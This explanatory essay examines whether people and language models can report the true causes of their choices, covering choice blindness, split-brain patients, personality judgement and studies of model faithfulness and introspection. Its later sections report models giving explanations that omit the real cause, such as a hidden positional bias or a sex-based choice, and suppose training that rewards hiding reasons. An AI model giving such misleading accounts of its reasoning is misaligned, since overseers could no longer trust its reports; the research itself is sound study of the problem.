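People may have relied on what they already knew about themselves rather than on introspection. A man might know from past experience that he hates small homes and assume that he had chosen accordingly. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains deciders' whole advantage over observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the decider in traits such as age and race did no better than other observers. But the researchers accept that they haven't ruled it out. They suggest changing how much weight people give to different features in a way nobody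 would expect, perhaps with a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether people can report the change.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. But the experts were almost exactly right about the share of people who would describe their method correctly, which they predicted would be 36% on average.

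People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is measurement error, because a correlation calculated from only nine attributes is imprecise. But none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. So a person's confidence that he knows why he chose a home is only weak evidence that he does.

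### Which influences people can report

These results are compatible with most of what Nisbett and Wilson found, because the two sets of studies concern different kinds of influence. The shoppers, the people in Maier's laboratory and the students who said "Tide" were responding to things they had no reason to consider relevant, whereas the people choosing homes were responding to attributes in a table that they were meant to compare. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would accurately report an influence that was both noticeable and plausible, as the size of a home is.

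But they also expected observers to be about as accurate as the people themselves, and they were wrong about these choices. They might reply that deciding to go by size is a plan, and that they never denied that people know their plans. This reply works well for people who used a single attribute. It is less convincing for those who gave several attributes different weights and could still report them, unless weights count as plans too. It is hard to say which side is right here because there is no clear line between process and product.

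The same choice could be evidence both that people know some causes of their choices and that they miss others. Morris and colleagues varied the order in which the two homes appeared but asked people only about attributes and shortcuts. A woman who slightly preferred whichever home was on the right could have accurately described how much weight she gave each attribute without noticing that preference.

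It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. People choosing a real home aren't given a table of nine attributes, and few compare a hundred pairs of homes in one sitting. Morris and colleagues suggest that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has listed them. They also expect people to have more trouble noticing what influences their choices about other people, since people may not want to know about their own prejudices.

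The investor's original decision to buy was more like choosing a home. If he compared several companies' growth, debts and dividends, he can probably say which of these mattered most. Nisbett and Wilson mention studies in which the factors stockbrokers said they relied on were at least somewhat related to those they actually used. They attribute this to training, since stockbrokers explicitly learn what to look at, but Morris and colleagues' results suggest that training may not fully explain it.

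His decision to keep the share is different. He almost certainly notices the 100 he paid, since it is on his screen, but he doesn't think of it as a reason to keep a share, so it is unlikely to occur to him as an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are especially likely to overlook the influence of comparisons and starting points of this kind. "I'm waiting for the market to recover" is also what many people would guess if asked why a stranger was keeping a losing share. His explanation could still be true, but his giving it is weak evidence that he found it by looking inward.

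Experience may not correct the investor either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. If he sleeps well during the most stressful week of his life, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him. The investor's explanation is just as hard to disprove, because he can take a rise in the market as proof that he was right to wait and a fall as a reason to wait longer.

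## Explanations people invent for their own choices

Nobody can check directly whether the investor is waiting for the market to recover. In some experiments, though, researchers know that a person's stated reason can't be the real one, usually because they have tricked the person into explaining a choice he or she didn't make.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to swap some of the photographs people chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the person then had to explain the choice. For three of those six, each photograph had a copy of the other one hidden behind it. The experimenter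 slid over the hidden copy while his sleeve covered the chosen photograph, so people received the face they had rejected.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

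Most people then explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Some explanations could apply only to that face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Other explanations could apply only to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. In 2006, Johansson et al. used a computer to compare the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, and found very few differences. One person said that a face they had rejected looked kind, like a good friend.

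### Pensions and politics

People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tested a situation closer to the investor's. They had 98 people build pension portfolios from lists of funds, then showed each person the portfolio on a screen and asked why they had chosen it. In two of the five portfolios, the researchers had secretly replaced one fund. People noticed between 28.5% and 37.2% of the replacements. This is a range because the experiment ended as soon as someone noticed a subtle replacement, so the researchers had to guess whether that person would have noticed a cruder one.

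One person chose a low-risk fund of American and European bonds. When it was replaced with an Asian fund, this person explained the choice by saying that Asia was booming. But only 20% of the explanations of unnoticed replacements contradicted the original choice in this way. In 62%, people described the fund they had originally chosen, and the remaining explanations were vague or empty. The raters counted doubtful cases as descriptions of the original fund, so 20% may be too low. Even so, many of these people seem to have remembered their reasons but not looked closely at the screen.

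People often accept altered answers even about their political opinions. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people in the street about 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another with answers that favoured the opposite side, then stuck it over the original answers. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

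The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of people accepted a total that placed them with the opposing coalition. Afterwards, 10% switched coalitions and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, while people whose answers had not been altered hardly changed. The researchers' headline figure of up to 48% open to switching also includes 12% who were undecided throughout.

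This effect on votes may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people they surveyed in person missed most of the altered answers, but nobody who favoured a candidate switched to the other one. Some of them argued that the survey hadn't covered what they really believed. An online version, which over 3,000 people completed, also found no significant effect on voting intentions.

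### Noticing without saying so

All these figures depend on people speaking up, and a person who notices a swap may have reasons not to. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with a computer version of the task. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, the participants picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, which usually happens when something surprises people.

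Many participants said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Ten people never reported a swap, and eight of them admitted they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. If they did so knowingly, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere.

The result was weaker in a second experiment that used faces, as the original study had. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. In both experiments, people also went through eight swaps and had five seconds to look at each picture, which made the trick easier to spot. Some may have worked out afterwards which pictures had been swapped by asking themselves which one they would have chosen.

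People also seem to notice more swaps when they trust the experimenter less. In one experiment in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, a fake computer error interrupted the task and an actor came to fix it. When he seemed incompetent, people reported 44% of the next swaps, compared with 11% when he seemed competent. The difference had mostly gone by the last swap. Still, it suggests that people often trust the experimenter over their own memory, which is reasonable because experimenters rarely hand people the wrong photograph.

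Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to questions about schools and the environment, then had half the people only read the answers back and the other half explain them. People corrected about half of the alterations. A week later, opinions in both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more among people who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. Politeness can't easily explain these results, because someone who was only humouring the experimenter would have had little reason to hold a different opinion a week later.

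So some people do sincerely explain choices they never made, though probably fewer than the 2005 study suggested.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most of these *split-brain* patients, speech depends on the left hemisphere. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga tested what happens when such a patient has to explain something that the right hemisphere started. His best-known trial, which Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* sets out, went like this:

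1. The patient saw two pictures side by side. Information about the one on the left, a snow scene, reached only his right hemisphere. Information about the one on the right, a chicken's foot, reached only his left.
2. He then chose matching pictures from a set of cards that both hemispheres could see. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel.
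3. The experimenter asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that produced his speech had no information about any snow.
4. He answered at once. According to Gazzaniga's own short account, on a page of The Planetary Society, he said that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

In another trial, the same patient stood up when the words "stand up" appeared on his left. *A little history goes a long way* reports that when asked why, he said he needed to stretch. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an *interpreter*, a system that constantly produces explanations for whatever the person does. It uses the information available to it, which in these cases didn't include the real cause.

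An outsider who saw only the chicken's foot and the shovel might well have given the same explanation as the patient. Nisbett and Wilson described this pattern in people with undamaged brains.

Researchers now doubt that these patients' brains are as divided as the story implies. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by scientists who disagree about the subject, points out that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in view. Earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there. In some experiments, patients also did equally well whether they answered aloud or with either hand, although what they could do with a picture depended on which side it appeared on. Some information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact, or one hemisphere may pick up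 cues from tiny movements that the other causes. The reviewers agree that they can't yet tell from the evidence whether such a patient has one consciousness or two.

Even if the patient in Gazzaniga's trial had some vague awareness of the snow, his explanation was wrong and he gave it without hesitation. A more serious limitation is that very few people have had this operation, and all of them had lived with severe epilepsy. The trial shows that a person can confidently explain a choice without access to its cause, but it can't show how often other people do so.

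### Reasons for turning over a card

The psychologist Peter Wason found something similar in ordinary people who had not been deceived or had surgery. In his *selection task*, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of the four cards: "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other."

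Most people choose the A and the 4, or just the A. The correct answer is the A and the 7. Only a card with an A and a number other than 4 would break the rule, and the 7 might have an A on the back. The 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 4.

Now suppose the rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other." A card breaks this rule if it has both, so the right cards are different:

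| Card | Could it break "If A, then 4"? | Could it break "If A, then not 4"? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, if the back isn't a 4 | Yes, if the back is a 4 |
| D | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes, if the back is an A |
| 7 | Yes, if the back is an A | No |

Most people again choose the A and the 4, and this time they are right. In 1975, Wason and his colleague Jonathan Evans gave people both kinds of rule and asked them to write down their reasons. With the negative rule, people typically explained, correctly, that they chose the 4 because an A on the back would prove the rule false. With the positive rule, the same people chose the 4 again but said that an A on the back would prove the rule true.

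If people had solved the negative version by looking for cards that could break the rule, they should have done the same with the positive version and turned over the 7. They didn't, even when they had just explained the principle correctly. Wason and Evans thought people chose the cards named in the rule, a habit called *matching bias*, and then found a justification that fitted. People wouldn't give "the rule mentions a 4" as their reason, because it isn't a good one.

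It would be quite a coincidence if participants reasoned differently in the two versions and both ways of reasoning happened to pick out the cards named in the rule. It is still possible, since the word "not" could have made them think about breaking the rule. Evans and Wason also told people the "solution" and asked them to justify it. Different groups got different solutions, some of them wrong, and people confidently justified whichever one they got. This shows how easily people can find reasons for any answer, though not that they always explain their own answers this way.

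### When people run out of reasons

People sometimes keep a moral judgement even when they can no longer give a reason for it. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had not been harmed. Many ended up saying they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. He argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, much as a lawyer does for a client.

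Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that the students had good reasons. In their own studies, many people didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong regardless of its consequences, which is also a reason. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Haidt's students may have stopped giving a reason because the interviewer wouldn't accept it, even though they still believed it. People can also condemn a risk that turned out well, such as driving home drunk and arriving safely.

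Royzman's argument shows that people have beliefs that would justify their judgement, but not that those beliefs produced it. Disgust at the story may make someone doubt that it ended happily. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later found that many people who endorsed a reason from a list hadn't mentioned it themselves and didn't apply it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding is therefore weaker evidence than the card task, where researchers can compare a person's stated principle with what they do next.

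### Interpreting oneself like a stranger

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they themselves believe, want and have decided much as they learn this about others, by interpreting evidence. In his view, they have more evidence about themselves because they are aware of their own inner speech, mental images and feelings, but they have no direct access to the beliefs and decisions behind these.

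His theory predicts that people will misread themselves when the evidence is misleading, as when someone holds a photograph that she seems to have chosen. It also predicts that children will learn to understand their own minds as they learn to understand other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some evidence for this from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Young children who have just been tricked can't say that they believed something false until about the age when they can attribute false beliefs to other people.

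The main objection is that the theory is hard to test once it allows people so much private evidence. For example, the people who chose homes described what had mattered to them better than observers who had seen all their choices. Carruthers could attribute this to remembered inner speech, while a defender of introspection would say that they knew it directly. According to the encyclopedia, even psychologists who stress how similar knowing oneself is to knowing others allow some special access, and it is doubtful that anyone can do without it.

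On this theory, the investor hears himself think "it'll come back," notices that he has closed the sell form again, and concludes that he is waiting for the market to recover. His stomach also tightens, but he may take that for worry about the market. His wife infers his reasons in the same way from less information, though she may interpret it better.

### Reasons for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, rather than to find the true causes of their decisions. They predict that people will be lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons, but much more careful when they judge somebody else's.

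Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the researchers who discovered choice blindness. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if its answer was wrong. The theory also fits a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, in which 9% of students solved the card task alone, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed it.

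Critics object that people also reason alone, sometimes very well, as when someone checks a proof or plans a journey. Mercier and Sperber can answer that a skill may be useful for things it didn't evolve for. But if so, the origin of reasoning doesn't tell us whether a particular reason is false. A man who tells his wife he sold the car because it kept breaking down is justifying himself, and he may also be telling the truth. Listeners will stop trusting people they catch giving false reasons, so people have some incentive to give accurate ones.

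If Mercier and Sperber are right, the investor's explanation is mainly for his wife or the relatives he will see at the next party. "I'm waiting for the market to recover" makes him sound patient, which "I'd be embarrassed to sell" would not. If she showed him that the market had already recovered and his share hadn't, he would probably find another reason to keep it.

### No hidden motives to report

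The psychologist Nick Chater makes the strongest claim. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that people have no stable beliefs and desires to observe, and that the mind improvises an explanation whenever someone asks for one. He cites choice blindness as evidence. If people found their reasons by looking inward, he says, they should treat their real choices very differently from ones an experimenter had secretly swapped.

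This conclusion is too strong, because a false report in a rigged case doesn't show that ordinary reports are false. Someone who accepts a forged banknote evidently can't tell it from a real one, but the rest of her money may still be real. Johansson and colleagues themselves called the idea that confabulation might be the norm a "radical reading" of their results. Perhaps people explain all their choices by looking at the photograph and saying what they like about it. When nobody has swapped the photograph, they probably like the same things about it as they did a few seconds ago, so their explanation may be true even though they didn't find it by introspection.

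Chater's theory also does not easily explain how consistent people are. Most people who did not notice a change to their pension portfolio still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and the people choosing homes kept much the same priorities through a hundred choices. Chater answers that people remember their earlier improvisations and imitate them. If so, people still have something stable to report, even if it is a memory of past choices and not a hidden desire.

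Better questions can also help people report how they made a choice. Marchant and colleagues mention that in Claire Petitmengin's study, people noticed 80% of swaps after a guided interview about how they had chosen, compared with 33% without one. This shows that people can recover more of a decision than they usually do, although knowing which face they chose is easier than knowing why.

On Chater's view, the investor is neither secretly patient nor secretly ashamed. If he broke down and told his wife that he couldn't bear to look like a fool, he would be improvising again rather than revealing a hidden motive. That is hard to accept, because patience and shame would lead him to behave differently, for example in how easily he would sell a share that his brother picked.

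His explanation might start out false and later become true. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people moved furthest towards an opinion they had never held when they had to argue for it. If his wife keeps asking why he hasn't sold, and he keeps telling her that the market will recover, that may eventually become his real reason.

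## Self-reports compared with outside evidence

The investor believes he is being patient, and his wife believes he is ashamed. Finding out who is right would require evidence that doesn't depend on either opinion. Psychologists have mostly looked for such evidence about personality, which is easier to check than a single motive because it affects what people do again and again.

### What friends know better

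Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that the best judge of a person depends on the trait. Vazire expected people to know more than others about their own traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. Friends were expected to know more about very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these fairly in themselves.

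*Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes how Vazire compared ratings of 165 volunteers with how they behaved. The volunteers took an intelligence test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to stern experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Vazire's assistants then watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

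In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reported that people rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Neither group was more accurate about talkativeness or assertiveness, although Vazire had expected friends to be better judges of visible behaviour.

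Friends did better even though they rated people more highly than people rated themselves, because they gave their highest ratings to those who scored highest on the tests. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire wrote that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views "had almost no relationship to reality."

An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl fits the theory less neatly. Participants carried a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days. Participants and people close to them were about equally accurate overall about the participants' behavior, but participants knew better how much they argued, and those close to them knew better how often the participants went to class. One might have expected others to judge arguing better, because it is easy to observe and not very flattering.

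On this evidence, the investor is probably the best judge of how much the share worries him, but his friends can probably judge his shrewdness better than he can. Shame is harder to assess, because other people can't easily see it and the person who feels it may not want to admit it. Vazire's studies were also about lasting traits, and someone who knows he is an anxious person may still not know why he closed the sell form.

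### Programs that judge personality

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared personality judgements by people's Facebook friends with those of a program that used only the pages people had "liked". Questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers allowed the program to learn, for example, that people who like Salvador Dalí tend to score high on openness to experience. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, and the friends' judgements 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend and 300 for a spouse.

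The comparison favored the program, because the researchers had designed it to predict questionnaire scores, while the friends gave their opinions on a form with 10 questions instead of 100. A more serious weakness is that the study measured accuracy against the volunteers' own answers. If the investor thinks he is calmer than he is, a program that detects his nervousness gets a lower score than one that repeats his mistake. Vazire's results suggest that such mistakes are common for some traits. A study that treats self-reports as correct can't show that a program's predictions are more accurate than people's own views of themselves.

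The researchers partly addressed this by checking the judgements against other facts about people's lives. The program predicted things like drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends did, and it predicted some of them better than people's own personality scores did. This is better evidence that the program had learned something people's self-ratings miss, although liking a political party's page already largely reveals a person's politics.

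Language models can judge personality without special training. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven models transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind or keeping a daily video diary. The models' ratings agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the seven models' ratings worked best. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports that the ratings also predicted people's stress, their emotions and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. The study had just over 160 participants and did not collect ratings from their friends, so the comparison with friends relies on earlier research.

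Models do much worse with social media posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of people's Facebook activity. Even the averaged results correlated only weakly with self-ratings, from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. People may reveal less when they write for an audience. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* says that earlier studies had more success with long conversations than with social media. A model's stated confidence may not show whether it has enough evidence, though. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

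The models did best when people said what they were thinking, so they too depended on a kind of self-report, which they then interpreted. If the investor kept a video diary about his share, a model might detect that he repeatedly mentioned his relatives, even if he never connected them with his decision.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Language models also readily explain their answers. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the answer changes. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

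In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models then favoured the first option on new questions. When asked to explain their choices, they generally gave reasons other than the option's position, much like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right.

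Newer models, called *reasoning models*, write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make their explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which three of these models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But the study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

Tests like these are also becoming less useful, according to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because the best models now seldom fall for the hints. They tested 18 models in another way. A model might say, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer, which was another language model, then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient. If the explanation is faithful, reading it should help the observer. The researchers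 measured this as follows:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30%, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed (0.09 / 0.30). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative but far from complete. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that such explanations help human observers too.

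Some explanations are badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, which GPT-5.2 didn't mention in its explanation. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled every observer who read them.

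*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't how the model had done it.

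### Planting a concept

A model might still be able to report simpler facts about its internal activity. Lindsey tested this by adding patterns of activity with known meanings to a model. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded the model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text, much like the method that produces emotion vectors. He told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it and asked whether it noticed one. In one trial with the "all caps" pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

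Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model has registered that it is in the state, rather than merely being pushed to say a certain word.

The fourth condition is why researchers ask whether the model notices anything unusual. If they strengthened the concept of love in a model and asked what it was thinking about, it might answer "love" only because that word had become more likely. To report noticing a planted thought, the model apparently has to detect that something is odd. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the condition.

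Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey added it at a suitable layer and strength. The other models did worse. Even in the successful trials, the models may have made up some details, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense". These models are over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

A model may detect a planted concept without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), planting a concept in an open model raised the probability that it would say "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers explained how a model might detect a planted concept, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. The model evidently had the information but didn't use it in its answer without that explanation. Critics suspect that planting a concept disturbs a model enough to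 make it say "yes" more often to any question. The low rate of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because the researchers measured it when no planted concept was disturbing the model.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave language models a test much like the one in which people chose between homes. Adam Morris worked on both studies. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

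1. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, was buying a flat. They gave each character random weights, from −100 to +100, for five attributes such as ceiling height.
2. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights.
3. They had the models make new choices for each character and calculated the weights the models were actually using.
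4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Common sense can't explain these correlations, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the original models scored close to zero before the training. When the researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The additional training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had deliberately given them.

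These impressive scores don't show that the models introspected. Learning from Macbeth's choices may have taught them both to choose for him and to describe him. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether introspection explains the results.

### Giving an outsider the same evidence

Research on language models often omits Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether self-reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. For instance, the original GPT-4o was a poor stand-in for an outsider because, unlike the version being tested, it had not been trained on Macbeth's 50 choices. Another model trained on the same choices might have described his preferences just as well, in which case the tested version's reports would show nothing that a careful observer couldn't infer.

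Studies that compare a model's self-knowledge with an outside model's knowledge of it have mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes one in which a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' judgements did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models trained to explain those same workings, even when the other models were more capable.

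Mayne and colleagues also found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Gemini 3 instead of GPT-5. The model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. But the replacements came from models that hadn't studied the original model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started from odd things that models do in ordinary use. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two quantities in it had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The researchers collected many such cases and trained models to predict which changes would alter their behaviour.

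Training models to predict their own behaviour worked, but not because they had special access to themselves. When the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same records of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour equally well. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves. Three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity did not make outsiders' predictions more accurate.

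Larger models may describe themselves more accurately than these two, and a model may describe its internal activity more accurately than it predicts what would change its answers. But for now, there is only weak evidence that a model can identify the causes of its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider can. That evidence is probably weaker than the evidence from the people who chose between homes.

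### How far the likeness to people goes

People often say that language models confabulate, and the word fits the results quite well. Claude's account of carrying the 1 resembles the answer of the man who said he could stand electric shocks because he used to build radios. Both are plausible explanations that an outsider might also have given. But confabulation has to be sincere, and nobody knows whether a language model can be sincere.

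False explanations may also have different causes in people and in Claude. A person may never have noticed the real cause of what he did, or may have forgotten it. Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, while its way of adding developed separately because it produced right answers. Nothing in its training required the description to match the method.

In one experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident, whereas most people who received the wrong photograph explained why they had chosen it. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity just before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. It seems to have checked its earlier activity for something like an intention.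 People may do this too, but psychologists cannot plant an earlier intention in someone's mind to test it.

Training that rewards models for hiding their real reasons could also produce false explanations, which would be more like lying than confabulating. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this in a task where models predicted people's incomes. Explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. Apparently the models had trouble describing how they used complicated information and had not been trained to conceal prejudice. But the task gave them little incentive to hide anything, so the result may not apply to tasks that do.

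Outside evidence is much easier to get about a model than about a person. Researchers can give a model the same question 30 times, then change one word and repeat the test, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. The investor's wife may think he would have sold the share if he hadn't boasted about it at the family party, but she can't repeat the party without the boast to check.
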